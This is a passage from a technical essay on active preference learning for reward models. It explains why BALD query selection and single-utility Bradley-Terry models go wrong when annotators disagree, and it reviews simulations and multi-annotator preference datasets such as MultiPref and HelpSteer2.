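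Changing the fitting method cannot solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two options and two groups of equal size. Option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option b is worth 3 to the first group and −1 to the second, an average of 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to the first group and −3 to the second, an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, so any method that always returns the same scores for the same data must get the order of the averages wrong in at least one population.

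Repeated queries on a contested pair can therefore measure the share of people who prefer each option as precisely as needed, but no number of queries can show which option does more good on average.

### An even split becomes a tie

When annotators split evenly on a pair, the fitted utility function gives both options the same score, whether people find the options equally good or firmly disagree about them. Because the scores are equal, the model also predicts that the two options have the same chance of beating any third option.

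A person may be undecided between two options because they are indifferent or because they are conflicted. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference, such as over whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, from conflict, such as over whether it should spare your mother or a thousand strangers. They prove that Bradley-Terry and related models are the special case in which evidence of both reduces to one score difference, and indecision appears only as noise around it. When one such model is fitted to two firmly opposed groups, the same reduction makes the population as a whole look nearly indifferent.

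BALD treats ties in a particular way. Let g be the score gap and p = 1/(1 + e^−g) the predicted chance that someone prefers the first option. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so if the posterior for g is narrow with variance v, the variance of p is about

(p(1 − p))² × v

For a narrow posterior, BALD is approximately the variance of p divided by 2p(1 − p), as derived above. Substituting gives

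BALD ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × v

in nats. An apparent tie scores 0.125v and a 90–10 pair scores 0.045v, so at equal variance the tie scores 2.8 times as high.

The earlier finding that BALD scores contested and lopsided pairs alike after 100 labels each depended on all the evidence about a pair coming from its own labels. Those labels leave a gap variance v of about 1/(n × p(1 − p)), so the lopsided pair had 2.8 times the variance, which cancelled its smaller p(1 − p) factor in the BALD score. When pairs share a utility function, answers to other questions also reduce v. Two pairs can then have equal variances but very different predictions, and the variances no longer cancel the difference in p(1 − p).

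Statisticians arrive at the same factor in a different way. In their review of experimental design for preference learning, Liu and colleagues describe a comparison as informative when the options' features differ greatly and the preference probability is not too close to 0 or 1.

Favouring queries near a tie is right when people are nearly indifferent. Adding 0.1 to the utility gap between the options then moves the share choosing the first option by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points when answers split 90–10, so answers near a tie give a more precise estimate of the gap. If the tie comes from two camps with strong opposite preferences, hardly anyone is close to switching, and the same addition moves far fewer people than the model predicts.

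### How a contested feature spoils a different measurement

To see what this costs, suppose a system is learning how much politeness adds to an answer's score. The true value is 0.5 for everyone. The system has learned from other comparisons that accuracy adds 2.2, which is also true for everyone. It has learned that brevity adds 0, but this is an average over two equal camps, for whom brevity is worth 2.2 and −2.2. It can ask about three pairs:

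- a polite answer against a blunt one that is otherwise the same
- a polite, brief answer against a blunt, long one
- a polite, accurate answer against a blunt, inaccurate one

The expected information about a small politeness effect is ½ × (slope)² × v / (P(1 − P)), where P is the share of people who choose the polite answer and the slope is how fast that share rises with the effect. In a Bradley-Terry model the slope is P(1 − P), which gives the BALD formula. On the pair that also differs in length, P is still about 50%, so the model's slope is about 0.25. The true slope is 0.09, because one camp chooses the polite answer 90% of the time and the other 10%.

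| What differs besides politeness | BALD under the fitted model | True expected information | Politeness value the fit converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125v | 0.125v | 0.50 |
| Length (contested) | 0.125v | 0.016v | 0.18 |
| Accuracy (agreed) | 0.045v | 0.045v | 0.50 |

BALD scores the contested pair 2.8 times as high as the accuracy pair, when the ratio should be reversed. It also scores the contested pair the same as the clean test of politeness, which carries nearly eight times as much information.

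The last column shows a worse problem than wasted labels: the estimated effect of politeness depends on which pairs the system asked about. Politeness raises the polite answer's share on the contested pair only to 54.6%, so the fitted model, which does not include the camps, estimates the effect as 0.18. More answers of the same kind would make the system more certain of 0.18, and no one could detect the mistake from the contested answers alone.

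### Two hypotheses that are both wrong

The problem is worse when the model can't represent an even split. Suppose a system allows only two hypotheses, that people prefer brief answers or that they prefer long ones. Under either hypothesis, each annotator's choice matches the preference 90% of the time. Suppose also that people are in fact evenly split.

The system starts by assigning 50% probability to each hypothesis, the case for which BALD was 0.53 bits in the previous section. The first answer reduces the entropy by that amount and raises the probability of one hypothesis to 90%, although neither hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other.

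When the system is 90% confident in the brief answer, it predicts an 82% chance that the next person will also choose it (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A vote for "brief" would raise its confidence to 98.8%, with an entropy of 0.10 bits, and a vote for "long" would lower it to 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Using its own predictions, the system expects an average entropy of 0.26 bits after the vote, which is 0.21 below the current 0.47. But the two votes are equally likely, so the true average is 0.55 bits, and the vote increases the system's uncertainty by 0.08 bits on average.

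| Lead of one answer over the other | Belief in the leading hypothesis | Fall in entropy promised by BALD (bits) | True average change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.21 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.030 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.003 | +0.03 |

The odds between the hypotheses depend only on how many more votes one has than the other, not on how many people have answered. Each vote multiplies or divides the odds by 9, so the log-odds follow a random walk, going up or down by 2.2 with equal probability. Their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of answers, but they keep returning to zero, at longer and longer intervals. The belief is therefore near certainty most of the time, sometimes in one hypothesis and sometimes in the other, and never settles on either.

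Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox and use it to explain why Bayesian methods assign near-certain probabilities to doubtful evolutionary trees. In their version, a fair coin is tossed and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. The chance that the posterior probability of either hypothesis lies between 1% and 99% is 27% after 1,000 tosses, 9% after 10,000 and under 1% after a million. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) cites work that found similar random-walk behaviour more generally, when the models being compared are equally misspecified.

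The two hypotheses needn't be equally wrong. When Yang and Zhu compared 42% with 60% for the same fair coin, the 42% hypothesis was closer to the truth and would be favored with enough tosses. After 1,000 tosses, though, 14.8% of simulated datasets still gave more than 99% support to the 60% hypothesis. A population that splits 52–48 could mislead a system in the same way for a long time.

In this example, BALD's false certainty about the contested pair does more harm than the extra queries. Suppose the system moves on once a pair's score falls below 0.02 bits, which happens when one option leads by three answers. Reaching that lead takes nine answers on average when people split evenly, and 3.7 when 90% of people agree. The system therefore collects about five unnecessary labels on the contested pair, then stops with 99.9% confidence in a view that half the population rejects.

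That calculation treats the pair in isolation. If the two hypotheses concern brevity in general, every later comparison that involves length adds a step to the walk. Whenever the lead returns to zero, the BALD score is again 0.53 bits for all the pairs that depend on it, and the system goes back to selecting queries about brevity.

### When BALD is misled

The two examples have different causes. In the politeness example, the system learned that people split evenly on length, but it modelled the split as indifference and used that to interpret answers about something else. This can happen whenever pairs share features, which reward models rely on to generalise to new options.

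In the two-hypothesis example, the assumed noise was too low. A reliability of 90% ruled out a 50–50 split, so the system had to treat each vote as strong evidence. Fixing the noise level is harmless only if the scores are free to shrink. In the preference-learning version of BALD, Houlsby and colleagues fix it at a constant because halving all the scores has the same effect on predictions as doubling the noise. But a prior that favors large gaps between options limits how far the scores can shrink, and a small set of confident hypotheses prevents them from shrinking at all.

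Approximate posteriors can cause the same failure even when the underlying model could represent a split. For example, ten networks in an ensemble, each trained on a different resample of the answers, might memorise individual labels instead of learning how often people choose each option. If five networks predict 99% for the first option of a contested pair and five predict 1%, the ensemble's BALD score is 0.92 bits, while an exact calculation with 100 evenly split labels gives 0.007 bits. The ensemble's score is higher because it contains only the two extreme hypotheses.

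### When it recovers

Adding the missing hypothesis, that people choose the brief answer 50% of the time, fixes the two-hypothesis example. If all three hypotheses start equally probable, then after ten answers that split five to five, the new one is 165 times as probable as either of the others, and BALD falls to 0.006 bits. After twenty answers that split evenly, BALD is 0.00004 bits. Yang and Zhu note that the same addition resolves the fair-coin paradox.

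*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) studies a nearly identical case, with hypotheses of 20% and 80%, and points out that the problem disappears if the model allows every rate in between. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model allows them all. If people split evenly on length across all pairs, its brevity weight converges to zero, the posterior narrows, and BALD's score for these pairs falls in proportion to 1/n, as it would with separate answer rates. Exact BALD therefore stops selecting these pairs when it should.

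The coin example doesn't generalise to the same paper's regression problems with many parameters, where allowing all the values in between wasn't enough. To guarantee learning as fast as with a correct model, the set of hypotheses must generally be closed under mixtures, meaning that any weighted average of two predictive distributions in the set is also in the set. This condition matters for mixed populations because a population of experts and beginners is a mixture of two utility functions. Averaging the predictions of two Bradley-Terry models doesn't usually give a Bradley-Terry model, as the three-way contradiction over brief, medium and long answers showed.

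Raising or fitting the noise level is a simpler repair. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found that when a linear model is wrong, choosing questions for their information causes less bias if the model assumes noisier observations. In the regression experiments of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, standard Bayesian methods did badly in nearly every test with a wrong model, and one of the few exceptions was a method that fixed the noise level well above the best-fitting value.

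Using a single noise level for all pairs only partly solves the problem. Suppose half the pairs split 50–50 and the other half 90–10. The reliability that best fits all the answers is about 70%. On a contested pair, a lead of three votes then produces a belief of 93% instead of 99.9%, so the random walk is slower but continues. The system also predicts 70% agreement on pairs where it should predict 90%. The noise level has to vary by pair for the system to predict agreement correctly on both kinds.

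How one fits the noise also matters. A standard method chooses the noise value that makes the observed data most probable, but this failed in the 2014 paper's experiments with a wrong model. Some statisticians instead adjust a learning rate, which controls how strongly each observation moves the posterior. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested several ways of setting this rate on a misspecified logistic regression, and none overcame the bias when the misspecification was fairly severe. Neither paper dealt with preferences, but Bradley-Terry models use the same mathematics as logistic regression.

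A more complete fix is to include the camps in the model. Houlsby and colleagues derived a version of BALD for models with nuisance parameters, which affect the answers but aren't what the system is meant to learn. This version averages over the nuisance parameters before taking the entropy in the second term, so uncertainty about them counts as noise. They had in mind parameters such as the smoothness of the utility function. If the nuisance parameter is instead an anonymous annotator's camp, the formula gives the contested pair in the politeness example its true value of 0.016v. This works only if the model already describes the camps correctly, and anonymous answers may not be enough to work out that description. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of scores rather than a single score.

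### What theory says about choosing queries with a wrong model

The politeness estimates of 0.50 and 0.18 are an example of a general result about how fitted parameters depend on which pairs the system asks about. In *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, Bach (2006) analysed a family of models that includes logistic regression. He found that the fitted parameters converge to the same values whatever questions the learner asks if the model is correct, but that these values generally depend on the questions if it is wrong, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data.

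Bach's other exception is importance weighting. The learner weights each answer by how common that kind of question is in the target population, divided by how often the selection rule picks it. If contested pairs make up 20% of the pool but 80% of the queries, their answers get a weight of 0.25 and all the others get a weight of 4. This brings the fit back to what random sampling would have produced, but by a standard approximation, 1,000 answers weighted this way are only as informative as about 300 unweighted ones. The method also needs every pair to have some chance of selection, which a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair doesn't provide. It doesn't separate the camps either, because it still fits a single utility function to everybody.

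Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, put a limit on how much damage an unrepresentative selection can do. They split a learner's squared error into three parts:

- the error of the best function the model allows
- the distance between that function and the one the learner has fitted
- an interaction, which is positive when the two errors point the same way and negative when they offset each other

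Their upper bound on the total multiplies the model's own error by the largest ratio of a question type's frequency in the target population to its frequency among the queries. In the example with 20% and 80%, that ratio is 4, for the uncontested pairs that the system neglected. BALD computes expected information gain, which has no term for representativeness or for the interaction.

The error may be smaller than the fourfold bound, and Tang and colleagues say they don't know how tight the bound is. They added both missing terms to the selection rule and tested it with deliberately wrong models on three tasks: fitting curves, locating sound sources and timing blood samples after a drug dose. It beat random selection and plain information gain. In the sound and drug experiments, however, the best rule also chose the least representative questions. So making queries resemble the target population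 isn't a complete remedy, and an unusual selection can even help if its errors offset those of the model.

Differences that cancel out across the full pool of queries may not cancel among the selected ones. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about language models that stand in for human annotators. A judge's departures from human preferences may balance over the ordinary mix of comparisons, but a selection rule that changes the mix can upset that balance. The same reasoning applies to groups of human annotators. Experts and beginners may shift a feature's weight in opposite directions by equal amounts over the full pool, but by unequal amounts over the selected pairs.

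These theorems show that if BALD oversamples any kind of pair on which the model is wrong, the fitted utility function moves. They don't show that BALD oversamples contested pairs in particular. Whether it does depends on the factor p(1 − p), on the features contested pairs share with other pairs, and on how the system approximates its posterior.

Other researchers have tried to make estimates of expected information gain more reliable. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that under a wrong model, questions can look highly informative but turn out not to be, as in the two-hypothesis example, where an expected fall of 0.21 bits in uncertainty became a rise of 0.08. It treats the choice of question as a game against an opponent who may distort the model's predictions by a limited amount, and chooses the question that does best in the worst case. *Robust Experimental Design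 via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual probability update with one based on a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong assumptions. This method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong. Both methods guard against misspecification in general, but neither adds information about who disagrees with whom to the model.

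The answers may not correct the selection. Sloman and colleagues point out that in linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative questions don't depend on the answers, so a learner could choose every question in advance and would never change them on finding that its model was wrong. They also found that the bias was worse when the model was further from the truth. In a logistic model the answers do affect the selection, but a split among annotators moves p towards 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. For a given variance in the score gap, evidence that people disagree about a pair therefore raises its BALD score.

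## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

Theory shows that fitting one utility function to people with different preferences can lead to poor queries and wrong conclusions, but it does not show how much harm this does in a system with several features and a limited number of queries. Simulations can measure this harm. A researcher specifies the true preferences, has a program answer comparisons according to them, and checks how close the learned preferences come to the true ones.

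### Simulated annotators who share one set of preferences

In most simulations, the annotators make mistakes but share the same preferences. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark of this kind for simulated robots. Its simulated annotator compares two clips of a robot's movement using a reward function that the researchers wrote, and imitates one human failing at a time. For example, it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, puts more weight on the end of a clip, or calls two clips equally good when their scores are close.

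On a task with a four-legged robot, choosing pairs by predictive entropy or by variation within an ensemble produced better-performing robots than choosing them at random. Lee and colleagues also counted ties, using the simulated annotator that could declare them, with a budget of 2,000 queries. The two uncertainty-based rules led to more ties than the other rules but still gave the best results.

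That is the closest any of these simulations comes to counting wasted queries, and it suggests that a query that ends in a tie isn't necessarily wasted. When everyone shares one reward function, a declared tie is accurate evidence that the two options have similar scores, unlike an even split on a contested pair.

Later work let annotators differ in more ways, but rarely in their preferences. As Liu and colleagues note, most methods that choose among annotators assume that the annotators differ in how reliably they pick the better option. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each annotator a known error rate, and *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) adds differences in expertise and cost.

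*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) allows for a minority with a different reward function. It simulates crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, and selects pairs by variation within an ensemble. Everyone labels each pair, and a weighted vote combines their answers into a single label for training the reward model. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it also removes the evidence of disagreement. If a crowd of 15 splits eight to seven, the reward model receives the same label as if everyone had agreed.

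### One person torn between priorities

Flanigan and Si simulate a different problem, in which one person has several priorities that can conflict. They had evidence of such people from transcripts of interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision from 18 people, eight of whom showed them on at least two choices.

In the simulation, a person chooses which of five candidates should receive something. Each candidate has five features scored from 0 to 1, and the person gives the features weights that add up to 1. In a query, the person sees two candidates and selects one. Flanigan and Si drew 40 sets of true weights from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two features.

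The learner is given the features and estimates the weights. It assumes answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a fixed noise level at which a utility gap of 0.22 gives a 90% chance of choosing the better candidate. In each round, it draws 50 possible queries at random, estimates the BALD score of each, and submits the highest-scoring one for an answer.

Two sums determine whether a person is indifferent or conflicted. The first adds up the sizes of the weighted feature differences, regardless of which candidate they favour. The second lets opposing differences cancel, and its size is the utility gap. A person is indifferent if the first sum is below a threshold. They are conflicted if the first sum is above that threshold but the gap, as a fraction of the first sum, is below a second threshold. For example, suppose somebody gives two features a weight of 0.5 each, and candidate A is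 ahead by 0.8 on one while candidate B is ahead by 0.7 on the other. The first sum is 0.75 and the gap is 0.05. With both thresholds at 0.25, this person is conflicted, because 0.75 is above the first threshold and the gap is less than a quarter of 0.75.

When the person isn't torn, they answer just as the learner assumes. Flanigan and Si tested three ways a torn person might answer: flipping a coin, following their most important priority that clearly favours one candidate, or choosing the candidate most like themselves.

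To measure the harm, they used the learned weights to choose among all five candidates and calculated the regret, which is the utility lost by not choosing the best one. The table gives average regret as a share of the average difference between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret as a share of the largest possible difference.

| How the person answers when torn | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
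|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chooses the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible. Each run continued until the estimates had barely changed for five rounds in a row, so the learner would have stopped with these errors. When the person followed the Bradley-Terry model on every pair, the error was negligible. Only the answers on torn pairs differed, so those answers must have caused the larger errors.

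The coin flips do harm because a Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50–50 split only when two options have equal utility, and a torn person's options may not. At these thresholds the gap in utility can be almost 0.25, for which the model predicts that the person will choose the better candidate 92% of the time. The learner also can't account for the extra randomness by shrinking all the gaps, because the weights must add up to 1 and the noise level is fixed.

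The other two ways of answering also push the weights in a particular direction. People who followed their top priority made it look more important than it was in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 0.13. People who favoured candidates like themselves shifted the weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

Average regret is small because moderately wrong weights usually still pick the best candidate, or one nearly as good. Large losses occur only when the set of candidates is unusual. A developer who tested the learned weights on ordinary cases could therefore miss the problem, even when the worst-case loss is 39%.

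These experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from BALD. Flanigan and Si used it in every condition so that the queries would suit each kind of answer. Random queries would also have produced distorted answers, though perhaps fewer, since BALD favours apparent ties when other things are equal.

### Letting people report that they are torn

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people say that they were undecided. They compared learners after a fixed number of queries, with results as follows when both thresholds were 0.4:

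| What happens when the person is torn | Weight error after 100 queries (maximum 2) | Average regret after 25 queries |
|---|---|---|
| They report it, and the learner uses the report | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| They must choose, and follow the Bradley-Terry model | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| They report it, and the learner discards the report | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The middle row is the best case for forced choice, because the answers are exactly what the learner expects. Reports of indecision still did better because they carry extra information. A vote for candidate A suggests A has the higher utility, but not by how much. A report of indecision shows that the gap is small or little is at stake, which narrows the possible weights from both sides.

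The learner that used these reports got its error below 0.05 after about 25 queries, which is few enough to ask a real person. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for indifference and conflict, and learning the thresholds along with the weights took hardly any more queries. Forced answers worked better only at the most extreme thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything.

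The learner that discarded the reports also came to select mostly pairs on which the person was indifferent as the threshold for indifference rose, and mostly conflicted pairs as the threshold for conflict rose. This is probably because a discarded answer leaves the posterior unchanged, so the same kind of pair scores highly again in the next round. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that a system with a wrong model can get stuck on similar queries in this way. The learner that used the reports selected a mixture of decisive and undecided pairs at most thresholds.

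This is the clearest simulated example of a system that keeps selecting queries it can't learn from. The cause differs slightly from the one suspected for contested pairs because the learner discards the answers rather than misinterpreting them. Developers who drop "can't decide" answers as useless data could produce the same loop.

The size of the gain depends on people reporting their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might overreport indecision to avoid the effort of deciding.

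### From one torn person to a divided population

A learner that doesn't record who answered can't distinguish an undecided person answering by coin flip from two equal camps with opposite preferences, so the coin-flip result is relevant to divided populations. But camps can disagree about pairs that an individual would find easy to decide.

Suppose half the annotators care only about one feature and the other half only about another. On random pairs, the two groups favour opposite candidates half the time. An annotator who weights both features equally would be conflicted on only about 12% of pairs at thresholds of 0.25. They would be indifferent on another 34%, but neither candidate has much of an advantage there.

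Suppose candidate A is ahead by 0.8 on one feature and candidate B by 0.3 on the other. The person with equal weights clearly prefers A, by 0.25. A Bradley-Terry learner with the same weights predicts that 92% of people will choose A. In the divided population, nearly everyone in one camp chooses A and about 95% of the other camp choose B, so A gets only 52%. Errors of this size on half of all pairs could well do more damage than Flanigan and Si measured, although they didn't simulate such a population.

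The benefit of reporting indecision mostly doesn't carry over to disagreement between annotators. Members of opposed camps are sure of their answers, so few would use an "undecided" option, however evenly the population was split. To detect the split, the learner would need data on who answered, or on how several people voted on the same pair. Flanigan and Si suggest their model could describe differences between people, with either one shared model or one per person, but leave this for later work.

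The self-similarity result is also hard to apply to groups of annotators. If dissimilar annotators each favour candidates like themselves, some of their biases may cancel, but similar annotators would give the learner much the same bias as one person.

### Simulated annotators who want different things

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to simulating a mixed population, though its simulations were meant to represent one inconsistent person. It compares BALD with random selection on simulated people who weigh between 3 and 15 features and answer up to 50 comparisons.

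In one test, noise was added to the utility gap after the person had weighed the options. BALD remained more accurate than random selection even with a lot of noise. Picking pairs near the learner's decision boundary, which is similar to selecting by predictive entropy, lost its advantage as the noise increased. These results agree with the earlier calculations for a single pair.

In another test, the person's weights were redrawn around a fixed average before every answer. This is mathematically the same as having a new annotator, with their own weights, answer each question. BALD then did no better than random selection at almost every noise level above zero.

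A likely reason is that a selection rule can get clearer answers from one noisy person by showing options that differ more, but this doesn't work for a group whose members weigh the features differently. Suppose the average utility gap on a pair is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the better option wins 84% of the time. Doubling every feature difference doubles the gap, which raises that to 98% if the noise stays the same. If the noise comes from differences in weights, it doubles too, and the figure stays at 84%.

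The advantage of choosing queries disappeared even though this simulated crowd is a mild case of disagreement. Its members' weights are scattered evenly around an average, so the majority agrees with the average weights on every pair, and one utility function can rank all the options as the majority does. A crowd split into opposed camps may have no such function.

Active selection could also do worse than random selection when preferences changed partway through. Keswani and colleagues replaced a person's weights with unrelated ones, as if a second annotator had taken over. With ten features, BALD was no more accurate than random selection, and sometimes less accurate, because it still chose queries partly based on the earlier answers. With five features, it recovered and overtook random selection within 20 comparisons on average.

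They also gave some simulated people preferences that depended on features the learner couldn't see, which is a form of hidden context. BALD's advantage shrank as more features were missing. Sloman and colleagues likewise found that the link between a worse model and more bias held in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) simulated a mix of people with different utility functions. The simulated people ranked six options at a time, because pairwise comparisons can't always separate the utility functions in a mixture. With two people and 15 random queries, the typical error of a learner that assumed one utility function stayed about the same, while the error of a learner that assumed two fell. Because the queries were random, the first learner's failure to improve wasn't caused by the rule for selecting them.

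Myers and colleagues then mixed five utility functions and selected queries by expected information gain, as BALD does. They compared learners that assumed one, three, five or seven functions, and only the single-function learner predicted people's rankings significantly worse. That learner meets all the conditions for the suspected mistake, but the test varied only the number of assumed functions, so we can't tell whether it did worse with selected queries than it would have with random ones.

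Volume removal led to larger errors than random selection even though the model was correct. Myers and colleagues tested it in a simulated moon-landing task with two people. It picks the query expected to rule out the largest share of the current posterior. For a two-way comparison, that is the pair whose predicted choice probability is closest to 50%, which predictive entropy would also pick. Information gain needed about 35% fewer queries than random selection and about 60% fewer than volume removal. The researchers explain that volume removal tends to pick options so similar that people can't tell them apart, so the wasted queries were probably near-ties rather than pairs on which the two people disagreed.

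Strong disagreement need not be a problem when the learner models each person separately. *LEMUR* (2026) simulated two teachers who gave increasingly opposed weights to two goals, up to 90–10 against 10–90. Using a separate reward model for each teacher preserved over 90% of the ideal performance.

None of these studies reports how many queries went to pairs on which annotators with different utility functions disagreed. A direct test would simulate groups of annotators with opposing preferences and train a learner that assumes they all share one utility function. It would run the learner with BALD, predictive entropy and random selection, and report both the number of queries on disputed pairs and the learner's errors for each method.

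Such a test could establish whether the selection rule causes the waste, and how much harm the rule does for a given division of opinion. It couldn't show how often real annotators are divided that way, because the researcher chooses the division. For example, the main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use a single simulated annotator who always prefers the option with the higher reward. When the researchers switched to labels from a crowd of real people, none of their active methods beat random selection. They suspect that the crowd's preferences were mixed, but they can't check this against the annotators' true utility functions, which are unknown.

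## What datasets with several labels per item show

Researchers can't observe real people's utility functions, but they can compare the labels that several people gave the same item. Datasets with such labels bear on two questions that simulations can't settle. The first is how much of the disagreement in real preference data comes from stable differences between people rather than from error. The second is whether a model's estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty stays low on items that people merely disagree about.

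### How often annotators split on a pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses two collections of paired chatbot answers, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs, and each annotator either rated one answer slightly or significantly better or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers used the individual annotations, which cover about 12,000 pairs.

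A pair counts as diverging here if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Annotators on both sides thought the answer they favoured was significantly better in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

These shares alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose everybody prefers the same answer in every pair, but each annotator picks the wrong one 12% of the time. Four annotators would then disagree on 40% of pairs, which is about the MultiPref figure. How the votes split is more informative. At that error rate, one disagreement in six would be a two–two split, compared with three in seven if annotators' preferences were evenly divided. Undecided annotators who choose at random would also produce three in seven, so vote counts can't distinguish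 indecision from firm disagreement.

Agreement varies widely across newer preference datasets. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large differences more heavily. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for three raters who judged 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs when they could also declare a tie. With only two options, each chosen half the time, 80% agreement would be a kappa of 0.6.

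Some of the spread comes from how researchers choose the pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model ranked 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 whose answers differed most in substance. In a dataset full of near-identical answers, annotators would report more ties and choose at random more often.

Some disagreement also comes from a lack of expertise. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers had a set of human-verified pairs relabelled. People working without language models matched the original labels 81% and 76% of the time in the two sets of results. Combining people, language models and retrieved examples raised this to 93% and 84%. The researchers note that annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths or coding problem. When annotators disagree about whether a program runs, a better-equipped annotator can settle it, but another like them may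 not.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request that the answers interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
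| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

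The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, so the examples above of brief and long answers are realistic.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The table supports that conclusion less than it might seem to. Its last row covers faults in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, but no row covers an annotator who clicked the wrong button. The researchers looked at each pair for differences that could explain the split, and nearly any pair has some. One of their examples pairs a 356-word answer about necklaces with a 53-word one. Length is an obvious reason to disagree there, but it would look like the reason even if the dissenting annotator had made a mistake.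 Counting the same differences in pairs on which everyone agreed would make the case stronger.

The calculation in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* would show how much of the disagreement is stable, but it requires knowing how often annotators agree with each other and with themselves on the same pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports only how often its participants agree with themselves, 68%, because nobody else judged their pairs. The missing rate can't be borrowed from another dataset. With the nearly 80% agreement from *TaP*, for example, two people would agree with each other more often than one person agrees with themselves, and the variance between people would be negative, which is impossible.

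The retest does help in judging how predictable people are. Participants repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences. If their two answers were independent draws with fixed odds, even a model with the exact odds would predict only 74% to 85% of strong preferences, depending on how the instability is spread over pairs. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% for people it hadn't trained on. Stable differences between people could therefore account for up to 12 points of the model's error, or almost none. This range is rough because only 46 strong preferences were retested.

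I would guess that much of the disagreement about length and technical level is stable, since both depend on what a reader already knows.

 Taste in creative writing may be less so, but neither dataset includes the repeated questions that would measure it.

### Reward models often see a clear winner on split pairs

The earlier calculations assumed that a model fitted to evenly split answers predicts close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do this. They trained models on each dataset in two ways, using either the majority's choice for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. They then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

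One HelpSteer2 model learned to predict helpfulness scores from the annotators' combined labels. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When annotators preferred different answers, the gap was 1.22. It rose to 1.34 when those on both sides had significant preferences, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

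The researchers also tested whether a small predicted gap could detect split pairs, using a score where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Training on every label didn't improve detection. On MultiPref, it made predictions less confident on all types of pairs, lowering the average probability for the favoured answer from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties, but the detection score fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44.

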